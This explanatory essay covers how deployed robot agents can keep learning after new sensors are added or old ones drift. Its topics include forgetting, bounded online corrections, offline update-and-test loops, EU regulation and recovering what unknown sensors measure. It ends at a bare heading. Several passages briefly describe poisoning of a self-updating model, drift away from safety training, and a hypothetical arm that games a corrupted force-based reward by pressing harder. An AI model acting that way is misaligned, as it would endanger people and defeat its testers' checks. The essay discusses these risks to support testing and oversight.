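# Letting a deployed agent learn from new sensors: methods, risks and checks after each update

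## What changes when a deployed agent gets a new sensor

A deployed agent is a robot or program working outside the laboratory that takes readings from its surroundings and acts on them. Engineers usually train such an agent on data recorded from one particular set of sensors, test it and then release it. Later the owner may add a sensor, or the old sensors may begin to give readings unlike the recorded data. The agent then receives input that its training did not prepare it for. One response is to let it keep learning while in use. The methods for this come from robotics and machine learning, and they raise a safety question because an agent that learns after its release gradually becomes different from the one its makers tested.

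Suppose a robot arm on a workbench has two cameras and a two-fingered gripper. Its policy, the learned function that turns what the arm senses into what it does, can pick up cups, wipe surfaces and put pegs into holes. Its owner now fits a force-torque sensor to each finger. Each reading has six numbers: the force along three perpendicular directions and the torque, or twisting force, about each of them. *CoinFT* (Choi, Low and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensor of this type that is about the size of a US quarter, weighs 2 grams, costs about $11 in parts and delivers 360 readings a second. The sensors belong on the fingers because a gripper's two fingers push in opposite directions, and those forces cancel at the wrist (*VTAM*, 2026).

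Force readings can help a lot, but only if the rest of the control system can act on them. Choi, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Compliant Manipulation with UMI-FT*, put one of these sensors in each finger of a gripper and trained several policies to wipe a whiteboard. A policy without force readings succeeded in 4 of 25 attempts. Another, which took the readings as input and used them to regulate its grip, succeeded in 7. The best policy, which also predicted how stiff the arm should be at each moment and passed that to a fast force controller, succeeded in 23. All the policies that used force had force readings in their training data from the beginning, unlike the arm on the workbench.

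### Why the trained policy has no place for force

The policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. *Multisensory Continual Learning* (Clark, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose MuSe experiment added force sensing to a camera-only policy, used a network with 479 million parameters.

The parameters start as random numbers. To train them, people steer the arm through a task many times while a computer records the camera images, the position of the gripper and the movement that the person commanded. The network takes each recorded moment as input and produces a movement of its own. An algorithm measures the gap between the two movements and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that narrows it. For policies that predict a movement directly, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*,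 write the quantity to minimise as

Σₜ ‖ f_θ(Iₜ, sₜ, L) − ΔAₜ ‖²

where Iₜ is the image at time t, sₜ the position and orientation of the gripper, L the instruction in words, ΔAₜ the demonstrator's movement and θ the whole set of parameters. This is imitation learning. Many current policies begin from a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet, and they go by the name of vision-language-action models, or VLAs. As *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes them, they typically take in several camera images, the state of the robot's own body and an instruction, and put out a short run of movements.

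Each input number needs its own parameters. In the network that Clark and colleagues used, the state of the gripper is a list of 16 numbers, which the network projects into an internal format of 1,024. Written as a single matrix, that projection has 1,024 rows and 16 columns, so six force readings would need six more columns. An engineer can add these quickly, but the arm will ignore force if they are filled with zeros, and every touch will disturb movements that worked before if they are filled with random numbers. Only training can supply useful values, and the arm's recordings contain no force data from which to learn them. *SimpleTouch* (2026) finds that touch is generally absent from the inputs that current general-purpose robot policies were built to use.

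### New sensors, changed readings and new surroundings

A new sensor extends a model's input from x to (x, f), where f is the new sensor's reading, and the training data contain no values of f. This is a bigger change than what machine learning researchers call distribution shift, in which the inputs keep their format but occur with different frequencies in use than in training, so that p_use(x) ≠ p_train(x). Distribution shift can happen when an old sensor's readings change or when old sensors are used in a new environment.

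Even a small change in a sensor's readings can sharply reduce an agent's success rate. Li and colleagues tested the VLA GR00T N1.7 on five household tasks with a real robot arm. Rotating the camera 15 degrees around the robot's base reduced the success rate from 64.7% to 14.7%, and a 5-degree rotation reduced it by 12.7 percentage points. Replacing touch sensors can cause the same problem. In *DexSkin*, Wistreich, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to turn a pen upright in the gripper, and to do so again after a person had knocked it back. The policy succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts with the original sensors, but in only 5 of 20 with replacements from another batch. A short calibration that matched the new signals to the old ones, without changing the policy, raised this to 14 of 20.

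Touch sensors wear out quickly and need frequent replacement. In a rubbing test in *PolyTouch* (2025), two units of a commercial touch sensor lasted 1.0 and 3.3 hours. Wear can also change a sensor before it breaks. *ShapeForce* (2025) replaces a force sensor with a soft wrist. After the wrist's flexible core had worn, the existing policy still put pegs into holes but failed to assemble a toy desk. Five new demonstrations restored nearly the original success rate. Temperature also shifts the raw signal of the CoinFT sensor by 1 to 3% for every 10 °C, although software can correct most of this using the sensor's built-in thermometer.

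Models now handle new surroundings better, at least in simulation. In December 2025, *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* reported that performance falls sharply under unfamiliar lighting or viewpoints, even in models trained on millions of demonstrations. Six months later, the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* lost only 1.6 points under new lighting and 1.1 against new backgrounds on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test suite, though it still struggled with objects in unfamiliar positions. The suite varies seven factors, and some of them, such as camera position and sensor noise, change the sensor readings but not the scene. A single robustness score can therefore hide whether a policy struggles with new scenes or with altered readings.

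The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and the readings alone may not be enough to tell which one applies. A dark image can come from a dim room or a dirty lens. If the arm learns from images taken through the dirty lens, it adapts to a fault, and its performance may drop again when someone cleans the lens. The agent also causes some of the shift. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how a small error in locating an object takes a robot into positions that no demonstrator visited, where it makes further errors.

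### Learning in service, and forgetting

Online learning means changing a model's parameters as data arrive while the system is in use. Agents can adapt without it. The method in *VLRLA* (2026) keeps every parameter fixed and conditions the robot's actions on a memory of earlier attempts and rewards. Chat assistants that seem to remember a user similarly look up stored notes, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Memory leaves the tested network unchanged, but it enters through the network's existing inputs. The network would still have no columns for the six force numbers, so it could use them only if someone first turned them into words or pictures.

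Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data sources while retaining what it learned before. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) describes this as an endless series of tasks, each with its own batch of demonstrations. The training can happen offline, as when a robot arm sends its recordings to a server and receives new parameters once a month, between jobs.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of old skills caused by training on new data. Researchers first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer. It happens because the same parameters serve many skills, while the training error on new data doesn't measure performance on the old ones. For example, a hypothetical policy with a single parameter w might have an error of (w − 1)² on the old task and (w − 3)² on the new one. It starts at w = 1, where the old error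 is 0. Training on the new task alone moves w to 3 and raises the old error to 4. Training on both with equal weight moves w to 2, with an error of 1 on each. If the old task counts three times as much, w stops at 1.5, and the errors are 0.25 on the old task and 2.25 on the new.

*Physical AI* gives the general form of this compromise:

L = L_new + λ_retain L_retain + λ_reg L_reg

The first term measures error on the new task, the second measures loss of old skills, and the third penalises unwanted changes to the parameters. The two λ weights set how strongly training protects what the arm has already learned. If they are too low, the arm forgets how to pick up cups, and if they are too high, it never learns to use its force sensor. In a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, the conflict is often milder than in the one-parameter example, because some settings may serve both tasks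 well. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that large pretrained policies forget surprisingly little. Clark and colleagues caution that this kind of research, including work on remedies such as replaying old data, has largely assumed a fixed set of sensors.

### Why force and touch come late

The simpler approach of training with every sensor from the start is impractical, according to Clark and colleagues, because datasets with force, touch or sound are far smaller than those with images alone and tend to be specific to particular hardware and tasks. Pictures from different cameras look much alike, but touch sensors have no common format. Some film the dents in a soft gel, and others measure magnetic fields or electrical capacitance. *UniForce* (2026) notes that converting touch signals into forces requires expensive paired recordings and a separate model for each sensor.

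Price has also held back the collection of force data. *TaF-VLA* (2026) describes precise force sensors as costly, fragile and hard to deploy in the numbers that large datasets require. The small commercial six-axis sensor that Choi and colleagues compared with CoinFT costs more than $1,200. Sensors at $11 should make new recordings much cheaper, but they cannot add force data to the many existing robot recordings made without it. For some years, policies will therefore probably continue to learn from images first and from force data afterwards.

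### Practice in late 2026

Most agents stop learning once they are deployed. In China Economic Net's *Turing laureate Sutton, Chinese sensor maker open robot 'kindergarten' in Beijing* (2026), Kris De Asis, a researcher at Openmind, the group Richard Sutton founded, says developers usually train a robot's behaviour from demonstrations, remote-control data or simulation, then freeze it and load it onto the machine. Large language models also run with frozen weights. This has some benefit, according to Transformer, because hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself after every piece of feedback.

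De Asis works on a project that departs from this practice. On 1 September 2026, Sutton's team and Tashan Technology, a Chinese maker of touch sensors, opened a robot learning centre in Shougang Park, Beijing. In People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026), a Tashan vice president said the centre aims to let robots learn through perception, action and feedback, not simply to train them in bulk. De Asis gave the example of a factory arm whose joints loosen with wear. Today an engineer repairs the joints, but a learning arm could find a motion that works reliably with the loose joints.

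The results so far are limited. A small, untrained spider-like robot learned to walk forward in about 40 minutes, rewarded only for moving forward, but De Asis called this a very specific case. Global Times (2026) reported seeing robots at the centre repeat movements and adjust them after physical feedback, but China Economic Net noted that human operators steered the robots by remote control during a media tour. De Asis named hardware as the immediate bottleneck, since a robot that breaks after a few falls cannot learn from falling. So some of the project's first milestones used touch and temperature sensors to trigger fixed protective reflexes, which involve no learning. The arm on the workbench could use its force sensors this way from the first day. In the whiteboard experiment, Choi and colleagues capped force at 25 newtons in the direction of the grasp and 20 in the others, whether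 or not the policy received force readings.

Other groups start with a trained VLA and improve it after deployment. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots whose experience on real tasks is used to update one shared policy. A fleet gathers data faster than a single arm, but a bad update would reach every robot that runs the policy.

### A test describes the system as it was

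Before release, the arm's makers run it through a set of tasks and count its successes. That count applies only to the parameters they tested, θ₀. Learning changes these to θ₁ and later to θ₂, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that θ₂ does as well as θ₀ on the old tasks. Even a frozen policy can do worse than it did in testing if a camera slips or the room changes, but engineers then know that the cause lies outside the policy. Once the policy learns, the cause could also be inside it. The original tests also contain no force readings, so even if an updated arm passes all of them, its makers will still not know how it reacts to a jammed peg or to a force sensor stuck at 10 newtons.

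*Physical AI* therefore calls for version control whenever learning changes the parameters, and for testing both new and old abilities before accepting a new version. Some evidence suggests that checking updates helps. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) retrains its policy on its own experience and adopts the result only if the targeted skills have improved. Over ten simulated tasks it succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% with a frozen policy and 65.8% with retraining on a fixed schedule and no check. The two learning versions also differed in when they retrained, so the check may not explain the whole difference between them. The check also covers only the skills that the update was meant to improve, so an update could pass while another skill declined.

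Wider checks take time. The camera experiment by Li and colleagues used 20 attempts for each combination of five tasks, four camera angles and three cameras, or 1,200 attempts per model. If each attempt took a minute, that would be 20 hours of robot time, so an arm that updated itself every night would spend most of the next day being tested.

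## Deciding whether the agent may learn while in use

Every changed version of the arm needs new tests, so its owner has to decide early how much of the system may change. The table lists the five main options, from least change to most, and roughly how soon the learning takes effect with each.

| Option | What the arm can learn | How fast | What its makers can test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy frozen and ignore the sensor | Nothing | Not applicable | The exact policy that will run |
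| Store experience in memory or context | Facts and past results, in a form the policy already accepts | From the next attempt | The policy, and its response to sample memories |
| Collect data, retrain offline and release a new version | Any skill the data cover, including the use of force | Days to weeks | The complete new version |
| Update a small added module online | Corrections to movements the policy already makes | Seconds to hours | The policy, and the largest correction the module can make |
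| Update the whole policy online | In principle, anything its feedback can teach | Seconds to hours | The starting version, and the limits placed around it |

### From a frozen policy to a fully adaptive one

While an arm runs a frozen policy, a computer can still record readings from the new force sensor alongside the camera images and start building the dataset that the original training lacked. These recordings show which forces the arm's current movements cause, but not how to respond to a jammed peg, because the policy never responds to force. To record such responses, a person has to steer the arm through movements that react to contact.

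Memory takes effect immediately, but it suits some kinds of learning better than others. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating the same language model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model was given three unrelated tasks in sequence (tool use, financial questions and biology questions), with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only SDFT, which changes the weights while keeping the new version close to the previous one, finished at or above the starting level on all three tasks.

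Written notes did better when the type of task stayed the same and the agent's own actions kept changing the situation, as happens inside a web application. In that setting, both a playbook of notes and ordinary weight training beat the untrained model at every length of task chain, although success fell as the chains grew. When facts changed and the model had to replace outdated knowledge, weight training guided by rewards adapted best, although noisy rewards could disrupt it. Notes and rewritten instructions were not enough on their own in most of the settings tested. This evidence comes from one fairly small language model that received no new kind of input. The case for changing weights is stronger for the arm, because its network has no input for force readings.

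*Physical AI* recommends matching the size of the update to the problem. If the fingers slip on one wet cup, the arm may only need a better estimate of that cup. If the gripper always closes a millimetre short, an engineer can correct one calibration value without changing the network. If pegs keep jamming because the cameras cannot capture the contact, the policy needs new data and retraining.

A small module that learns online offers a compromise. It can take in the force readings and adjust the movement that the frozen policy proposes:

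a = π_θ₀(x) + clip(g_φ(x, f), −δ, δ)

x stands for the original inputs, f for the force readings, π_θ₀ for the tested policy and g_φ for the module, whose parameters φ keep changing. The clip function limits the size of each correction to δ. Before the module has learned anything, testers can run the arm with the largest allowed corrections in every direction. But the limit applies only to one command at a time. If it were 2 mm and the arm received ten commands a second, corrections in the same direction could move the gripper 20 mm off course in one second, so the total offset needs a limit too.

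A small module may also learn too little. Cartridges, one of the eight methods in the language-model comparison, kept the main network fixed and trained a small component for each stage. It lost less performance than the rewritten instructions did when the task changed, but it didn't improve steadily across tasks. Because Cartridges compresses text and does not correct movements, this only suggests that a small module in a robot might have the same problem.

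Updating the whole policy online gives the arm the most freedom to change, but it limits what its makers can test in advance because the later parameters do not exist yet. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy towards actions that earn a higher numerical reward. According to *Physical AI*, conventional online versions often need a great many samples and can be unstable when the policy is a large VLA. A method named RECAP avoids this by collecting experience in batches and retraining between rounds, which leaves time to check each new version on the robot.

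### The offline update loop

*Physical AI* sets out a six-step procedure for such updates: log, find gaps, collect, update, validate and release. Each log record should include the model version, the instruction, the state of the sensors, the command, the outcome and any human intervention, and should distinguish failures from takeovers and recoveries.

Engineers then look for gaps, which show up as frequent failures, low model confidence, unfamiliar states and points where people stepped in. Suppose the arm's log shows 45 failures in 300 attempts to insert a peg, and 36 of them began when the peg touched the rim of the hole. The useful new data would be examples of what to do after this contact, including force readings, while more recordings of free movement would add little.

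One way to collect training data is to let the current policy run and have a person take over when it gets into trouble. This gives corrections for positions that the policy reaches but a perfect demonstration never would. Good movements from before the takeover can serve as ordinary demonstrations, and the person's corrections can teach recovery. A failed attempt can help train a detector that tells success from failure, but the policy should not learn to imitate the movements that caused the failure.

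The update runs on a copy, so the arm can keep working with the old version. The new version must meet requirements that engineers set in advance for new tasks, old tasks and safety limits. For risky work, testing starts in simulation or a restricted workspace and widens gradually. The old version stays available in case the new one performs poorly. *Physical AI* also calls for gains that hold up with different batches of objects and over sustained operation. An arm that has learned to insert one supplier's pegs, for example, may rely on the feel of that supplier's plastic and do worse with another's.

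### The argument that deployed agents should never stop learning

Offline updating leaves the policy fixed between releases. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that this wastes information whenever a reward signal is still available after deployment. A program that has solved checkers can stop learning because no better policy exists. But most real environments, they argue, are too complex for an agent to represent in full, so every policy it can reach will be wrong somewhere. They conclude that the best possible agent keeps searching for a better policy as long as it receives feedback.

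Four kinds of change can affect an agent after deployment. First, the agent's own behaviour changes its conditions: a recommendation system alters its users' tastes, and a robot arm wears down its gripping pads. Second, conditions change for outside reasons, such as the seasons, ageing hardware or a shifting market. Third, goals change, as when an owner wants gentler handling or a regulator adds a safety rule. Fourth, the agent meets situations that its training, being finite, did not include, such as rare disasters that it may treat as impossible.

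Their main evidence comes from two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day. Deploying a model and gathering the data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, introduced an algorithm in 2021 that learns from the outcomes of its own matches between drivers and riders. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million.

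These results show that learning in service can be worthwhile, but the conditions differ from those on a workbench. Cursor Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours, while a robot arm completes only 120 attempts at one a minute. A programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion, but a bad movement can break a cup or crush a finger. Cursor also releases a series of separate models, so its practice resembles a very fast version of the offline loop. Lyft's algorithm did update itself from live results, but the company first ran extensive experiments that switched back and forth between policies to compare their effects.

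The theoretical argument also has a gap. If every fixed policy is imperfect, the best possible learner may beat them all, but a particular learner may still do worse than a good fixed policy. Learning helps when recent experience predicts what comes next. Suppose the ideal grip force for each cup is either 9 or 11 newtons, at random. A fixed grip of 10 newtons is always off by 1, so its squared error is 1. A learner that copies the ideal force for the previous cup is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2. If the ideal force instead rose slowly as the finger pads wore smooth, the same learner would soon do better than the fixed grip.

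The argument also requires a reliable reward signal, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. The arm learned from demonstrations and has no such signal by default. A factory could measure how deep each peg went in, but a household has no instrument for judging whether the arm wiped a table well. The new force sensor might supply a reward, for instance one that penalises hard contact. A sensor stuck at a low reading would then corrupt both the arm's input and its reward, and the arm could learn to press harder while its score improved.

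### The argument for a fixed policy

Before release, engineers can search a fixed policy for failures, record them and set limits on its use. Those findings lose some of their value once the policy begins to change. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about general AI models and warns that continual learning could let a previously safe model drift into unsafe behaviour. Malicious users might feed the model harmful data, or it might accidentally lose its safety training while learning something else. The paper suggests monitoring after deployment as a remedy, and adds that much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

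Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is no safer, because as the world changes it either gets worse or needs human intervention, and both bring risks. They support this with a test environment in which a pendulum's joint gradually rusts. A fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

An agent that has stopped learning can get worse at its task when its sensors change, as the example of the slightly rotated camera showed, but worse performance is not always more dangerous. A robot arm that can no longer insert a peg may stop and wait for help, while one that is still learning may try pushing harder. The pendulum example shows that learning can compensate for wear, but a robot near people must also stay within its force limits while it learns, and its success rate doesn't measure whether it does.

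The case for fixed policies also has a weakness, because a frozen network can be part of a system that nobody has tested. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model's abilities depend increasingly on what people add to it after testing, such as software tools, extra computing time, specialised hardware or sensors. If the arm's owner connects the force sensor to a planning program that chooses instructions for the policy, the arm may attempt tasks that its makers never tried, even though the policy's weights stay the same.

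### Whether periodic updates settle the dispute

Regular offline updates respond to all four sources of change, but with a delay. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of adaptation, and say it can even count as genuine continual learning if the system triggers it itself. They still object that performance drops between updates and that people usually decide when to retrain and in what direction.

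How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the world changes and how long testing takes. Suppose the arm's success rate falls by a fraction r each day after an update, and that testing a new version keeps the arm out of work for h days. If updates come every T days, the arm loses roughly this share of its output:

loss ≈ rT/2 + h/T

The first term is the average decline between updates, and the second is the time spent on testing. The loss is smallest when T = √(2h/r). If success falls by 0.2 percentage points a day (an invented figure) and testing takes 20 hours, as in the earlier estimate for 1,200 attempts, the best interval is 29 days and the loss is about 6%. If success falls ten times as fast, the best interval is nine days and the loss is about 18%. The calculation assumes that the arm would otherwise work around the clock and that each update restores full performance. Testing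 on a second arm would reduce the loss considerably.

Offline updates are thus a good answer to the position paper for slow changes such as wear, but a weaker one for fast changes. Between releases, a small bounded correction can handle changes that are fast but simple, such as a shift in a sensor's zero point as the sensor warms up. Neither method can handle a sudden and complicated change, and an online learner probably could not either, since it would have to fail repeatedly before it had enough data.

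The disagreement about who decides is harder to settle. Behdin and colleagues regard human control over retraining as a limit on what the agent can discover, and cite planetary exploration as a case where human knowledge may fall short. On a workbench, people understand the task well and can check the result, so their control limits discovery less and provides more protection. A system can also start its own retraining but have to pass a test before the new version takes over, as one of the robot systems in the previous section did.

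One of the paper's practical recommendations does conflict with offline testing. Behdin and colleagues advise developers to treat saved copies of a model as evolving, whereas *Physical AI* calls for distinct versions. They also recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy. But if a robot arm injures someone and no record exists of the parameters it was using, investigators cannot reproduce the movement that caused the injury.

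### What the AI Act allows

The European Union's AI Act permits systems to keep learning after sale but sets conditions for those it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15(4), developers of these systems must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain (European Commission, *Article 15*). A robot arm that labels its own attempts as successes or failures and then trains on those labels has such a loop. If it labels a half-inserted peg a success, it will train on that error.

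Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment, the formal procedure for showing that it meets the requirements, after a substantial modification. *Article 43.4*, as worded on the compliance website myctrl.tools, exempts changes that a learning system's provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the purpose of the rule, adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

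Because a provider cannot list a neural network's future weights, it would presumably have to specify which parts may change, what data may change them, and which limits and tests will apply. This is fairly easy for the bounded module described above, but hard for a policy in which every parameter may change in response to anything the agent encounters.

These rules are not yet in full effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the Act's classification of high-risk systems and its main requirements, including Article 15. Both will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

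The same regulation took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. KAN reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this amendment came at short notice and was long contested. Articles 15(4) and 43(4) will therefore not apply directly to a robot arm that counts as machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 15, as well as the Act's provisions on matters such as quality management and monitoring after sale. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such monitoring is a way to deal sooner with the risks of systems that continue to learn. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 43.

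### Machinery, medical devices and aircraft

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It treats a physical or digital change as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Learning that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification, but the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the hazards it can foresee from how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. The machine must also keep evidence of changes to its software.

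The regulation is strictest where a learned component protects people. Its highest-risk group includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and similar systems built into a machine. An outside body must assess anything in that group, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that its maker retrains offline and then freezes.

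Regulators in other fields also deal with systems that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices agree on changes beforehand through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

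Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covered models trained offline and frozen at approval, but excluded models that learn in operation. The European Union's 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

### Applying the rules to the arm

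For the arm on the workbench, much depends on what the force readings control. If the policy uses them only to seat pegs, and a separate fixed program stops the arm above a set force, the learning part does not perform the safety function. If the learned policy decides when contact with a person's hand should stop the arm, it probably needs outside assessment. *Physical AI* gives an engineering reason to keep the safety stop separate from the learned policy. Penalties during training can teach a policy to avoid danger, but they cannot replace independent limits and emergency stops.

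The safest practical course is to keep the current policy in service, record force data, retrain offline and release each new version after testing. If the sensor's readings shift between releases, the plan can include a small correction with fixed bounds from the start. Updating the whole policy online would be hard to justify for a single arm, because the arm gathers too little data to gain much from it and each update would invalidate earlier tests.

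The owner is in a weaker position than the manufacturer, who may never have planned for a force sensor or for retraining. Adding them is a substantial modification only if the change also affects safety and requires the protective measures named in the European Union's Machinery Regulation. A retrained policy would probably meet that test if it pushes harder, so that the arm needs a new guard and a modified safety control system, but probably not if it moves at the same speeds and stays within the same force limits. The regulation does not apply if the arm is a research machine specially designed for temporary use in a laboratory.

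## Finding out what an unknown sensor measures

The owner of the workbench arm has a data sheet explaining that the twelve new numbers, six from each finger, are forces and torques. Other systems lack this information. *DeepFeatIoT* (Inan and Liao, 2025) describes sensor networks in cities and factories that lose the text describing each data stream, for example through network failures or flat batteries, leaving only the numbers. In the hardest case, an agent receives numbers with no description and doesn't know what its own motor commands do either. *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce and Kuipers, 1997) presents a method for this case that later researchers have built on.

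### From raw numbers to a model of the body

Pierce and Kuipers tested their method on a simulated robot in a 6-by-4-metre room. The robot drove on two treads, like a tank, and produced 29 numbers at each time step. Twenty-four came from distance sensors pointing in different directions, though one sensor was broken and always read 0.2. The other five were the battery voltage and four compass channels. The learning program started with no information except that it received 29 numbers and could send two.

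The program begins by comparing the channels over time. It sends a random motor command for one second, then another, and after five minutes it has 3,000 readings from each channel. For every pair of channels it calculates the average difference:

d₁(i, j) = average over t of |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)|

Neighbouring distance sensors usually face the same wall, so their readings are similar. The program also compares how often each channel takes each value, which distinguishes an on-off touch switch from a light sensor with a continuous range.

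Next, the program groups the channels. Two channels count as similar if, on both measures, the distance between them is less than twice the distance from each to its own nearest neighbour. The program then links similar channels into chains, so that sensors on opposite sides of the robot can join the same group even though they face different walls and may have little in common directly. In the test, all 23 working distance sensors formed one group, while the broken sensor, the battery and each compass channel stayed alone.

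The program then places each group on a map, looking for positions where the distance between any two points matches d₁. An exact fit for 23 points can take 22 dimensions, so the program keeps only the dimensions before the sharpest drop in the variance each one explains. Here it kept two, and the points formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor was. For a simulated camera with 25 light sensors, the same procedure recovered a five-by-five grid.

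Once the program has a map, it can measure how patterns of readings move across the map. It repeats a range of motor commands in different places, averages the motion each one causes, and looks for a few basic motions that combine to produce the rest. It found two basic motions that its commands could produce directly. Driving the treads in opposite directions turned the robot, and driving them together moved it forward or backward. The program then built on these motions to learn to follow walls.

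The robot's surroundings affect what the method finds. In a room 6 metres long and half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the robot often gave similar readings. The map then needed four dimensions, and the program identified three basic movements although the robot has only two. In a circular room, the program identified both movements correctly but found no quantity it could reliably control, because driving alongside a curved wall changed the distance to the wall in ways its models could not predict.

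The method also needs many similar sensors placed close together. Pierce and Kuipers warn that even four distance sensors may be too few to form a group. The arm's force and torque channels measure different quantities in different directions, so a map of them would mean little. The arm could still compare channels and learn how its commands change them. The whole method would suit a touch-sensitive skin with hundreds of sensing points.

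### Measuring similarity in bits

Average difference is a poor guide to whether sensors are related when related sensors give very different numbers. If the gripper closes on a cup and one finger reads +8 newtons while the other reads −8, the difference is large, but you can predict each reading from the other. Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani, in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*, therefore replaced the average difference, d₁, with a distance based on information theory.

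That distance starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain a reading is before it arrives. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a sensor X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A sensor that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. One that is always on has an entropy of 0, and one that is on 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because a guess of "on" is usually right. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. The information distance adds what remains in both directions:

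d(X, Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)

The table compares the two distances for pairs of two-valued sensors, each on half the time.

| How the sensors relate | Average numerical difference | Information distance |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree | 0 | 0 bits |
| They agree 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.94 bits |
| They are independent | 0.5 | 2 bits |
| They are always opposite | 1 | 0 bits |

When the sensors agree 90% of the time, knowing one reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, so their information distance, which adds the uncertainty in both directions, is 0.94 bits. Sensors that always give opposite readings have the largest possible numerical difference, but their information distance is 0 because each reading determines the other.

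This distance can mislead when a sensor is stuck on one value. A stuck sensor has no entropy, so in this example it is only 1 bit from any working sensor, closer than two unrelated working sensors are to each other. Engineers can avoid the problem by removing constant channels first, or by dividing each distance by the pair's joint entropy, which makes both distances 1.

The program has to sort readings from a continuous sensor into a limited number of bins before it can count them. Bins of equal width lose detail if most readings fall in a narrow range. Olsson and colleagues use adaptive binning, which moves the boundaries so that each bin holds about the same number of readings. When they reduced a greyscale portrait to five shades, equal-width bins kept about 1.97 bits per pixel, while adaptive bins came close to the maximum of 2.32.

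Adaptive binning would distinguish finely between the light forces that make up most of the arm's work. But with ten bins, the highest tenth of all readings would share one bin, so a firm grip of 15 newtons and a collision at 60 newtons could look identical. Adaptive bins are therefore a poor basis for detecting danger, even though they help to reveal how sensors relate.

### What a physical robot learned

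Olsson and colleagues tested their method on an AIBO, a Sony robot dog, which sat facing two cluttered desks and moved only its head. They reduced its camera image to 10 by 10 pixels and gave the program each pixel's red value as a separate channel, without the pixel's position. In each of ten runs, the head moved in random directions for five minutes.

The program recovered the grid well. The average error in the distances between pixels was 0.051, compared with about 0.52 for a random arrangement. After 10 frames the map had little structure, but after 1,000 it resembled the real layout. When about a third of the pixels reported red, a third green and a third blue, the error rose only to 0.061.

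The program then ran each of eight head movements 50 times and recorded the average motion across its map. This produced eight rules, each linking a motor command to its usual effect on the sensors. To test the rules, the researchers projected a picture on a wall, moved it in one of eight directions and checked whether the program picked the matching rule. It was right about 75 to 80% of the time from two frames and 90 to 94% from ten, compared with 12.5% for guessing. *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Visually Guided Movement* (2005) describes an earlier experiment in which the same type of robot measured the motion of a pink ball in a person's hand to choose a head movement that would follow the ball.

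These skills are modest, and the researchers supplied some of the knowledge behind them by choosing which two motors to use and providing a standard algorithm for measuring motion in images. The program also cannot determine the orientation of its map, and one map came out rotated by about 245 degrees and mirrored. This doesn't affect the robot, because its rules refer to the same map, but it would confuse an engineer looking for the top left pixel.

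In a related experiment, the robot saw only vertical contours, so all the pixels in a column gave matching readings and the program placed them at the same point. The map spread out correctly once the robot saw a more normal scene. The arm could have a similar problem if it only pushed pegs straight down. A force and the torque it causes would then always rise together, so the recordings would not show that they can vary separately.

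### Why the agent has to move

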